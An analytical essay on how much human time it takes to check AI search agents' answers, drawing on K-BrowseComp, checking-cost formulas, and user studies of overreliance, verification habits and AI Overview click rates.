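The sixty Korean questions give a rough idea of how much human time a correct answer takes. People spent the full half hour on each of the 44 questions they left unanswered, or 22 hours in total. They got nine questions right, so they spent an average of at least 147 minutes per correct answer. *K-BrowseComp* doesn't report how long the other 16 questions took. If they also took half an hour each, the average would be 200 minutes.

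GPT-5.5 gave 50 answers, and 26 were right. Most of the human time needed to use them is spent checking them. Nobody measured that time, so the table uses several assumed values.

| | Human minutes per correct answer |
|---|---|
| People searching | 147 to 200 |
| GPT-5.5, 5 minutes of checking per answer | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, 20 minutes | 38 |
| GPT-5.5, 30 minutes | 58 |

These figures assume that the checker rejects all 24 wrong answers and accepts all 26 right ones. A five-minute check probably isn't that reliable. If errors take five minutes to find on average, the checker would miss about nine of the 24, leaving the user with 35 answers, a quarter of them wrong. With 20 minutes per answer, the checker would miss less than one error on average.

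People's answers need checking too, since seven of the 16 were wrong. Each correct answer takes an average of 1.8 checks when people answer and 1.9 when GPT-5.5 does. The error rates, 44% for people and 48% for GPT-5.5, are too close to affect the comparison much. Almost all of the gap comes from the hours people spent searching.

The average also hides a large difference between the two halves of the test. On the human-written half, people spent at least 11 hours on questions they left blank and got one answer right. On the machine-written half, they spent between 56 and 83 minutes on blanks per correct answer. With half-hour checks, GPT-5.5 would have taken between 55 and 82 minutes per correct answer on that half, so its advantage there could disappear if checking is slow and nobody checks the people's answers.

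A user could also skip checking. Lijo suggests dividing the time a tool saves by the number of extra errors it lets through, which gives the time loss per error at which the tool stops being worthwhile. Using GPT-5.5's answers unchecked would have saved at least 22 hours and produced 17 more wrong answers than people did, or 78 minutes saved per extra error. Someone who loses less time than that to a wrong answer would be better off using the unchecked answers, even before counting the 17 extra correct ones.

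None of this includes the cost of running the model. The model also leaves the user with no usable answer to 34 of the 60 questions, compared with 51 for people.

### When an answer is hard to verify

BrowseComp and its successors use questions that are supposed to be hard to answer but easy to verify. *K-BrowseComp* adds the qualification that checking is easier once the evidence path is known. Its reviewers had that path because each question writer submitted the source pages, the steps to the answer and the intermediate results. Someone who receives only a song title from an agent has to work out which drama the song should come from before they can tell whether the song is right.

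Checking can be slow even when the checker already has the path to the answer. The students who verified BrowseComp questions for Chen and colleagues took about 24 minutes per question, including the time spent marking passages. At that rate, checking GPT-5.5's answers in the Korean test would take 46 minutes for each correct one. When the students rechecked samples of each other's work, they agreed a little over 80% of the time, so the assumption that checks are reliable is doubtful for questions like these.

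Checking takes AI agents less work than answering, but how much less depends on the question. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) had three models answer questions and then check proposed answers, and counted how often each model used its search tool.

| Searches to answer / to check | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | GAIA |
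|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 75.3 / 18.0 | 48.3 / 9.0 | 17.4 / 10.6 |
| K2 | 27.8 / 11.2 | 38.2 / 6.3 | 6.2 / 5.8 |
| Qwen3 | 32.4 / 11.3 | 18.8 / 9.7 | 9.7 / 7.9 |

On BrowseComp, GLM-4.5 used about a quarter as many searches to check an answer as to find one. On GAIA, whose tasks are simpler, K2 used almost as many searches for checking as for answering. If a question needs only six searches, confirming the answer means repeating most of them.

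The counts measure effort, and a quick check can still be wrong. Having GLM-4.5 check its own candidate answers and vote on them raised its BrowseComp accuracy from 36% to 45%, using about 100 extra searches per question. Generating more candidates without checking them took about 560 extra searches to reach 41%. Automatic checking was the better use of computing time, but more than half of the final answers were still wrong, in some cases because none of the candidates was right.

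#### Wrong answers that pass most tests

A checker who tests one or two conditions and then stops will accept many wrong answers. Zhao and colleagues split BrowseComp-Plus questions into separate conditions and had a model look for evidence on each. Wrong answers from GPT-5-mini passed 43% of these checks, and wrong answers from Gemini 3 Flash passed 81%, though the sample included only five wrong answers from each model. If the checks were independent, a person who picked conditions at random would need to test about four to have a 95% chance of catching a GPT-5-mini error, and about 14 for a Gemini error.

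The failed checks were rarely decisive, either. Only 5% of the checks on GPT-5-mini's wrong answers and 4% of those on Gemini's found evidence against the answer. The other failed checks found no support for it, which also happened in 3% to 5% of the checks on correct answers. After finding no support, a checker has to keep searching to find out whether the answer is wrong or the right page is just hard to find.

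Some checks succeed for the wrong reason. One question, whose reference answer was *The Little Mermaid*, asked which animated film a 2023 article had analyzed. It described the article's author as a past winner of the Henry Adams Medal, an architecture award, but the author and the medal winner were different people with the same name. Anyone who searched for the name and the medal together would have found a match and stopped checking.

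#### More than one right answer

Checking that an answer meets every condition doesn't show that no other answer does. Another question in Zhao and colleagues' audit asked for the former team of a professional video game player known as Teddy. The reference answer was Jin Air Green Wings, but Teddy also played for Ever8 Winners in 2016. An agent that answered Ever8 Winners would have been marked wrong, although a user who checked the answer would have found full support for it.

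For a user trying to identify one particular person or document, the more dangerous error is a candidate that can fit every clue the user gave and still be the wrong one. The reviewers for *LiveBrowseComp* could test an answer against a pool of rival answers, but a user with one answer from one agent cannot.

#### The wrong checker

The time needed to find an error depends on who is checking. *DeepFact* (2026), a study of how to check long research reports, found in a pilot that one difficult claim could take hours to settle and that a single report could contain hundreds of claims. Small differences in expertise mattered. Annotators with PhD-level knowledge of training language models by reinforcement learning were slower and made more errors when they checked a report on document retrieval, as were retrieval experts when they checked a report on reinforcement learning.

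If k₀ is an hour instead of five minutes, and the other costs stay as in Lijo's example, the threshold rises from 0.85% to about 10%. At a 48% error rate, the best checking time would be an hour and a half per answer, and one answer in ten would still be wrong after checking.

#### Repairs that fail

Lijo's example allows ten minutes for a repair. That is plausible for a misread figure in a company report, but replacing a wrong answer to a hard web question means starting the search again. Most of the searches people made in the Korean test failed. At the rate they found correct answers, each replacement would take at least 147 minutes.

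If a repair takes 147 minutes, the threshold in the ten-hour example rises only to 1.1%, so checking is still worthwhile. But if an escaped error wastes less than 147 minutes, repairing it takes more time than it saves, and the formula no longer applies.

A user in that situation can discard the answer instead. R then stands for the loss from having no answer, which may be small for a curious reader and large for a lawyer with a filing due. The user can also run the agent again with little effort. The retry method that Ou and colleagues tested needs no human searching, but the user has to check each new candidate answer.

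### A reviewer with the wrong error rate

A checker who believes that the agent errs less often than it does will stop too soon. If the believed error rate is too low by a factor of *m*, Lijo shows that the average loss per answer, once escaped errors are included, is

k₀ × (m − 1 − ln m)

With k₀ = 5, a checker who underestimates the error rate tenfold appears to save about 12 minutes per answer but loses 33.5 minutes overall. A checker who overestimates it tenfold loses only seven minutes, so when the error rate is uncertain, it is safer to guess high.

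Relying on agents' stated confidence could easily cause a mistake of this kind. If GPT-5.5 was overconfident throughout, its calibration error on the human-written Korean questions implies that its stated confidence averaged about 78%, but it was right 46% of the time. A checker who relied on that confidence would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of about 2.4 and, according to the formula, would let through 2.4 times as many errors.

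Lijo tested how a false error rate affects an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reviewer checked short briefs that a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, had drafted from company filings. Each brief gave revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies, nine figures in all. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so a full check came to 27 minutes and was worth doing if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

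The reviewer saw the same 40 drafts under different instructions, and 30% of the drafts contained an error. When Lijo gave it the true rate, it checked every draft and no wrong figure got through. When Lijo told it the rate was only 3%, it made no lookups on 29 drafts, and nine briefs went out with a wrong figure. Using the time values in the instructions, the false error rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes in escaped errors.

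The reviewer reasoned correctly from a false error rate. At the stated rate of 3%, skipping the check would lose an expected 18 minutes, less than the 27 minutes a full check takes. Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed the planted error, it corrected the figure. A warning to treat the stated error rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model wrote that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing, and seven wrong figures got through.

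This supports the claim that misplaced trust leads to less checking and more missed errors, at least for an AI reviewer told the costs in its instructions. It doesn't support the formula for the best checking time. When Lijo varied the stated error rate, 96% of reviews included either no lookups or all nine, although under the formula the number should increase gradually.

The task was also much easier to check than a web search. Nine lookups were certain to reveal any error, whereas a person checking a BrowseComp answer may look for hours without finding a page that settles it. All the errors were planted, because the drafting model made none of its own in 140 briefs. The study tested one reviewer model and no people. Its only author works on AI software and prepared it with substantial help from Claude.

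### Choosing which answers to check

So far every answer has received the same amount of checking. If an agent states how confident it is, the user can check the doubtful answers and accept the rest. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, measured how much work this saves on the kind of documents that financial firms handle, such as fund terms and client records. Ahuja ran six tasks on four models with three sets of instructions:

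- perform the task
- perform it, quote a source passage and state a confidence for each item, and decline if the document gives no answer
- do all of that, then reread the output against the source and correct it

The reviewer aimed to leave at most 1% of items wrong. For each set-up, Ahuja used half of the cases to choose a confidence threshold, below which a person would check every item, then applied that threshold to the other half.

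| | Accuracy | Share needing review | Set-ups that met the 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| With sources and confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 |
| With a second reading | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 |

Asking for sources and confidence halved the review work, although the answers were slightly less accurate. The second reading cut the review work by another five points but nearly doubled the running time, from 12 to 22 seconds. Ahuja says only the arrangement with the second reading missed the error target, but the version without it also missed the target in three of its 20 set-ups.

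The saving looks larger than it is because Ahuja assumes that, without stated confidence, a reviewer must check 100% of the items. A reviewer who checked items at random could get from a 5.2% error rate to 1% by checking about 81% of them. Stated confidence cut that share to 49%, which is still a useful reduction. The study can't show how much the sources contributed, because the instructions introduced them together with the confidence ratings and the review threshold used only the ratings.

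The errors in Ahuja's study also differed from those of a browsing agent. In four of the six tasks, the model worked from short artificial documents, and the reviewer knew which document held the answer. On the two tasks that used real filings, no setup met all of Ahuja's criteria for production use. When models summarized real filings, a correct claim carried higher confidence than a wrong one only 52% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%, so a confidence threshold is of little use there.

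Results for search agents are mixed. Ou and colleagues found that confidence was far too high on BrowseComp but still separated better answers from worse ones, and sorting answers by confidence requires only that separation. Confidence may be less useful for sorting answers from newer models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of models from six companies, found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in almost all of its answers, while Claude Fable 5's ratings varied more. In the part of the test that buried the evidence, a reviewer who checked only answers with confidence below about 80% would have missed 72% of the wrong answers that had a numerical rating.

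Search can make a model's confidence ratings less reliable. *Look It Up* (2025) compared four models with and without web search. Search raised accuracy, but it also raised calibration error in all four, from 10% to 17% for GPT-5 and from 8% to 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If a user had set a confidence threshold based on answers from memory, it would therefore let too many errors through once search was on.

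Checking source quotations has a similar weakness. Ahuja counted a quotation as sound if the passage appeared in the document. This catches invented sources, but an agent that has settled on the wrong candidate can still pass by quoting a real page about it. One of Ahuja's reference answers was also wrong, so two models lost points for correct responses and a third looked perfect because it made the same mistake. All the automatic checks passed, and Ahuja noticed the error only because the result seemed implausible.

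The error rate is the biggest obstacle to applying the 49% figure to hard web questions. Ahuja's models got about 5% of items wrong, so a reviewer who could tell which items were right could safely skip most of them. GPT-5.5 got 24 of its 50 Korean answers wrong. Even if it had rated every wrong answer below every right one, a reviewer aiming for a 1% error rate would have had to check all 24.

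## Whether people check, and whether checking helps

The calculations so far assume that users check answers whenever checking is worthwhile. In experiments, many people who could easily have checked an AI's answer did not, and those who did were not always more accurate.

### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1, and the researchers made it answer three questions wrong. A button below each answer opened Google's results for the question. Participants could also use any other website or chatbot, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

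Whether people checked depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited an ordinary website for every question and 63 never visited one. Participants were no more likely to visit one when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They were somewhat more likely to visit one if they thought the question was hard for a chatbot, and much less likely if they trusted chatbots in general.

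Yazan and colleagues measured this trust after the six questions, although they treat it as something participants brought with them. Someone who had looked things up and found several of the chatbot's errors would probably report less trust afterwards, so the study can't separate the effect of trust on checking from the reverse. The split between people who always check and people who never do doesn't depend on this measure. If anything, the study understates the share who never check, because the researchers removed anyone who agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished within five minutes.

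Checking also did little good. Participants who visited more ordinary websites were no more accurate, probably in large part because the researchers chose topics on which sources conflict and used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. One question asked which non-primate animals first recognized themselves in a mirror. The reference answer was bottlenose dolphins, from a 2001 study, but several websites credit Asian elephants, which passed a similar test in 2006. A participant who looked up "Asian elephants" could easily find a page that agreed.

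People who opened more AI pages, such as other chatbots or search summaries, were more accurate. But in the researchers' breakdown, the same person was no more accurate on questions where they opened more AI pages than usual, so the advantage may lie in the kind of person who uses several AI tools. This gives little support to the researchers' suggestion of checking a chatbot's answer with another AI tool.

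The experiment also randomly assigned participants to either a neutral chatbot or a warm one that began with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. The odds of choosing the chatbot's wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm version. The effect on right answers was almost as large but narrowly missed statistical significance, so it is unclear whether warmth has a stronger effect when the chatbot is wrong or makes people agree more whether it is right or wrong.

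### A reliable assistant that turned wrong

All of those participants had a chatbot, so the experiment can't show how they would have done without one. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) included a group with no AI. Its 917 participants each answered three rounds of three questions about YouTube videos, giving 8,253 answers in all. Each participant got either short videos (under a minute) or long ones (one to five minutes). The group with no AI had only the videos. A second group also had an assistant, running on Gemini 3 Flash, that could process the videos and answer questions about them. A third group had the same assistant, but in the last round the researchers instructed it to give plausible false answers.

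The table shows accuracy on the long videos, partly worked out from the differences that the paper reports.

| | Watched the part with the answer | Did not watch it |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86% | 50% |
| Accurate AI | 93% | 85% |
| AI giving false answers | 81% | 17% |

People chose whether to watch, and those who watched were probably more careful in other ways, so the table overstates the benefit of watching. But the harm from the false answers is too large for this difference in care to explain. In the last round, 60% of the third group's answers on long videos came from people who had not watched the relevant part.

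On average, people with the AI assistant worked about 10% faster on short videos and 25% faster on long ones. By the last round, the gain on long videos was 37% with the accurate assistant and 24% with the false one, which suggests that some people noticed a problem and slowed down. On short videos, people asked the assistant and then watched the relevant part for 7.9% of questions with the accurate assistant and 15.7% with the false one. On long videos, the shares were 9.9% and 13.8%. Average confidence stayed at about 4.5 out of 5 in every group, so most people who had accepted a false answer did not suspect that anything was wrong.

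Møller and colleagues acknowledge that their design encouraged trust by making the assistant accurate for two rounds before it started making errors. Participants made much the same mistake as the AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment, which skipped its checks when told that errors were rare. But six good answers are weak evidence of reliability, because an assistant that was wrong 39% of the time would still get six in a row right about one time in twenty.

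### Passages and explanations

Products can make checking quicker by showing the evidence next to the answer. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of doing this. They asked 162 people to judge 15 AI-generated answers to questions about three short articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the third had an explanation written by a language model.

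| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per correct judgment | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Accepted answers that were wrong | 11% | 9% | 21% |

The last three rows follow from the two above them. If people accept a fraction *b* of the wrong answers, and 30% of all answers are wrong, then

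share accepted − share judged correctly = 0.6b − 0.3

For the explanation group the left side is 0.057, which makes *b* about 0.59, so they caught only 41% of the errors.

The differences in overall accuracy between the three groups could be due to chance, but the groups made different mistakes. People who read explanations accepted almost everything. Since 70% of the answers were right, this lowered their accuracy only slightly, but a fifth of the answers they accepted were wrong. People who read passages caught about twice as many errors but rejected more correct answers. That trade makes sense when a missed error does serious harm and a wrongly rejected answer only needs a second look. In the checking model, the average time to find an error was about 34 seconds with the full article, 49 with explanations and 20 with passages. Explanations were quick to read, but the time per error was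 high because people caught so few errors with them.

The test put explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and say whether it was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes objected to wrong answers anyway. An AI that looked for errors or argued both sides might have helped people more. Irons and colleagues also recommend the full article for complicated answers. On lists and summaries, people given the article were clearly more accurate than those given explanations, and probably more accurate than those given passages.

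All three groups had an easier job than someone checking a browsing agent. Each answer concerned one short article, and a correct judgment took less than a minute on average, compared with about 24 minutes per question for the students who verified BrowseComp.

### How often people open the links

The researchers also excluded participants who rarely opened the supporting material, so the table describes people who were at least trying to check. Outside experiments, few people open the sources an AI gives them. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) draws on the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. Of their 68,879 different Google searches, 12,593 produced an AI summary. They opened a link in the summary on 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

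The 1% figure is not the share of people who check, because some of the 8% may have been checking the summary against an ordinary result, and other people may have searched again. Many searches aren't worth checking. Pew Research Center counted only the first three links in each summary, and it collected the summaries in April, by which time some had probably changed. But so few people click the links that hardly anyone would notice when a page fails to support the summary, which Oumi found was common in AI Overviews.

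Participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment also rarely followed the chatbot's links. Only 1% of the ordinary pages they visited were ones the chatbot had cited, so those who checked mostly ran their own searches. This may be the better habit, since a cited page can support a wrong answer and a new search might turn up a better one.

The browsing data can't show that summaries cause people to click less, because summaries appear more often for some kinds of search than others. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) later analyzed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* and found that the difference in clicks remained after they allowed for query length, query form and each person's habits. They still warn against drawing causal conclusions.

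A field experiment has since provided causal evidence that AI Overviews reduce clicks on ordinary results. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 people who installed a browser extension for two weeks. For a random group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. On searches that triggered an Overview, people who could see it clicked on 0.38 ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for people who could not. Removing the Overviews did not change how many searches people made or how satisfied they were. The experiment did not measure whether people who clicked less also got more wrong answers.

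### Effort and stakes

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people behave this way because they weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, not because they are lazy or gullible. This is roughly how they should decide under the checking model. The researchers tested their explanation in five experiments in which a total of 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong.

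In easy mazes, people accepted wrong suggestions as often with an explanation as without one. In harder mazes, where working out the route alone took more effort, explanations made people less likely to accept a wrong suggestion. Explanations that were easier to follow helped more. In a test with 114 people, higher pay for correct answers also reduced reliance on wrong suggestions.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, reviewed earlier experiments with conflicting results and proposed that an explanation helps only as far as it lets a person verify the answer, which a description of the AI's reasoning usually doesn't do. They also think most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. The maze results don't contradict them, because a route drawn through a maze is unusually easy to trace, while a claim about which team a player joined in 2016 has to be looked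 up.

The comparison by Irons and colleagues fits this rule well. The passages contained evidence that people could compare with the answer, while the explanations mostly contained arguments for it. The comparison also shows that less effort doesn't always mean better checking. People decided fastest and missed the most errors when they had explanations, because the explanations made it easier to reach a decision but not to find out whether the answer was right.

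Evidence for the role of effort is mixed. People in the video experiment skipped the relevant part more often when the videos were long, as Vasconcelos and colleagues would predict. But the chatbot questions all carried the same 10 pence bonus, and some people checked every one while others checked none. People may value their effort differently, which would make the theory less useful for predicting when a particular person will check. None of the 2026 experiments varied the stakes, so that part of the theory still rests mainly on the maze test with 114 people.

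People with more at stake don't necessarily use the aids they have. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers use chatbots for tasks from their own work. None of the participants who used Gemini tried its built-in feature for double-checking answers, but they were a handful at most, since most participants used other tools. Expressing doubt in the answer itself may work better. In a pilot by Sohn, Hong and Park, in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, six people opened the source 70% of the time when the answer began with "I'm not sure" and 30% when it did not.

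### People with AI against people without it

Most of the human baselines in earlier sections compare a person with a model. But someone choosing how to search is deciding between searching with AI and searching without it. The model's error rate isn't enough to decide this, because its user may catch some errors and miss others, or stop reading sources that would have given the right answer.

Several experiments have randomly assigned people to use either AI search or traditional search. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), people researched products with either a chatbot-style search tool or an ordinary search engine. The AI group finished faster and asked fewer but more complex questions. Their decisions were about as accurate as the other group's when the tool's information was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. Highlighting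 parts of the answer according to the model's confidence made people substantially better at spotting the errors.

Other comparisons also found little difference when the AI was mostly right. Møller and colleagues cite experiments in the US and UK in which people learned about as much about politics from chatbots as from Google. But Yazan and colleagues describe a medical experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which people with AI were less accurate overall than people without it, even though they could also look things up. Those who did look things up accepted fewer wrong answers.

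Whether AI helps therefore depends on how often it is wrong. Let *R* be people's accuracy when the AI is right, *W* their accuracy when it is wrong, and *N* their accuracy without it. If the AI is wrong on a fraction *e* of questions, people with it score (1 − e)R + eW, which beats *N* only if

e < (R − N) / (R − W)

The long-video results give a rough estimate of the limit. Suppose people skip the relevant part of the video 60% of the time with AI and 25% of the time without it, which is close to what happened. Then *R* is about 88%, *W* about 43% and *N* about 77%, and the limit is about 25%. If the assistant were wrong more often than that, people would be less accurate with it than with the videos alone. This estimate ignores the time saved and assumes people would not become more suspicious as they saw more errors.

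The limit can't be carried over to other tasks because it rises when people do badly on their own. People got only 15% of the sixty Korean questions right, so an assistant could be wrong on most of them and still raise accuracy. Comparing people with and without AI is also less informative for the hardest browsing questions, because when the user can neither find nor check the answer, the combined score mostly reflects the model's accuracy.

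The error rates in these experiments are also artificial. The chatbot was wrong on half of the questions, the answers about threatened animals were wrong on 30%, and the false video assistant was wrong on more than 90%. Participants had many chances to notice that something was wrong. Someone using a product that makes an error once in fifty answers has fewer chances, and may catch a smaller share of the errors.

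A comparison group without AI is also getting harder to find. Yazan and colleagues first linked their search button to a version of DuckDuckGo that had no AI summaries, but people in the pilot abandoned it for Google. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, 42% of searches triggered an AI Overview. The largest of these experiments, a *Washington Post* trial in which some of 37,561 readers got an AI answer above their search results, may not measure accuracy. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyzes which news those readers went on to read.

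The most important gap for measuring hallucination is that people in these experiments could rarely decline to answer. Møller and colleagues required an answer to every question, and Yazan and colleagues offered four options, none of them "don't know". In the Korean test, people working alone left 73% of the questions blank. With an assistant, they might have answered many of those questions wrongly instead, a change that neither of the first two experiments could have detected.
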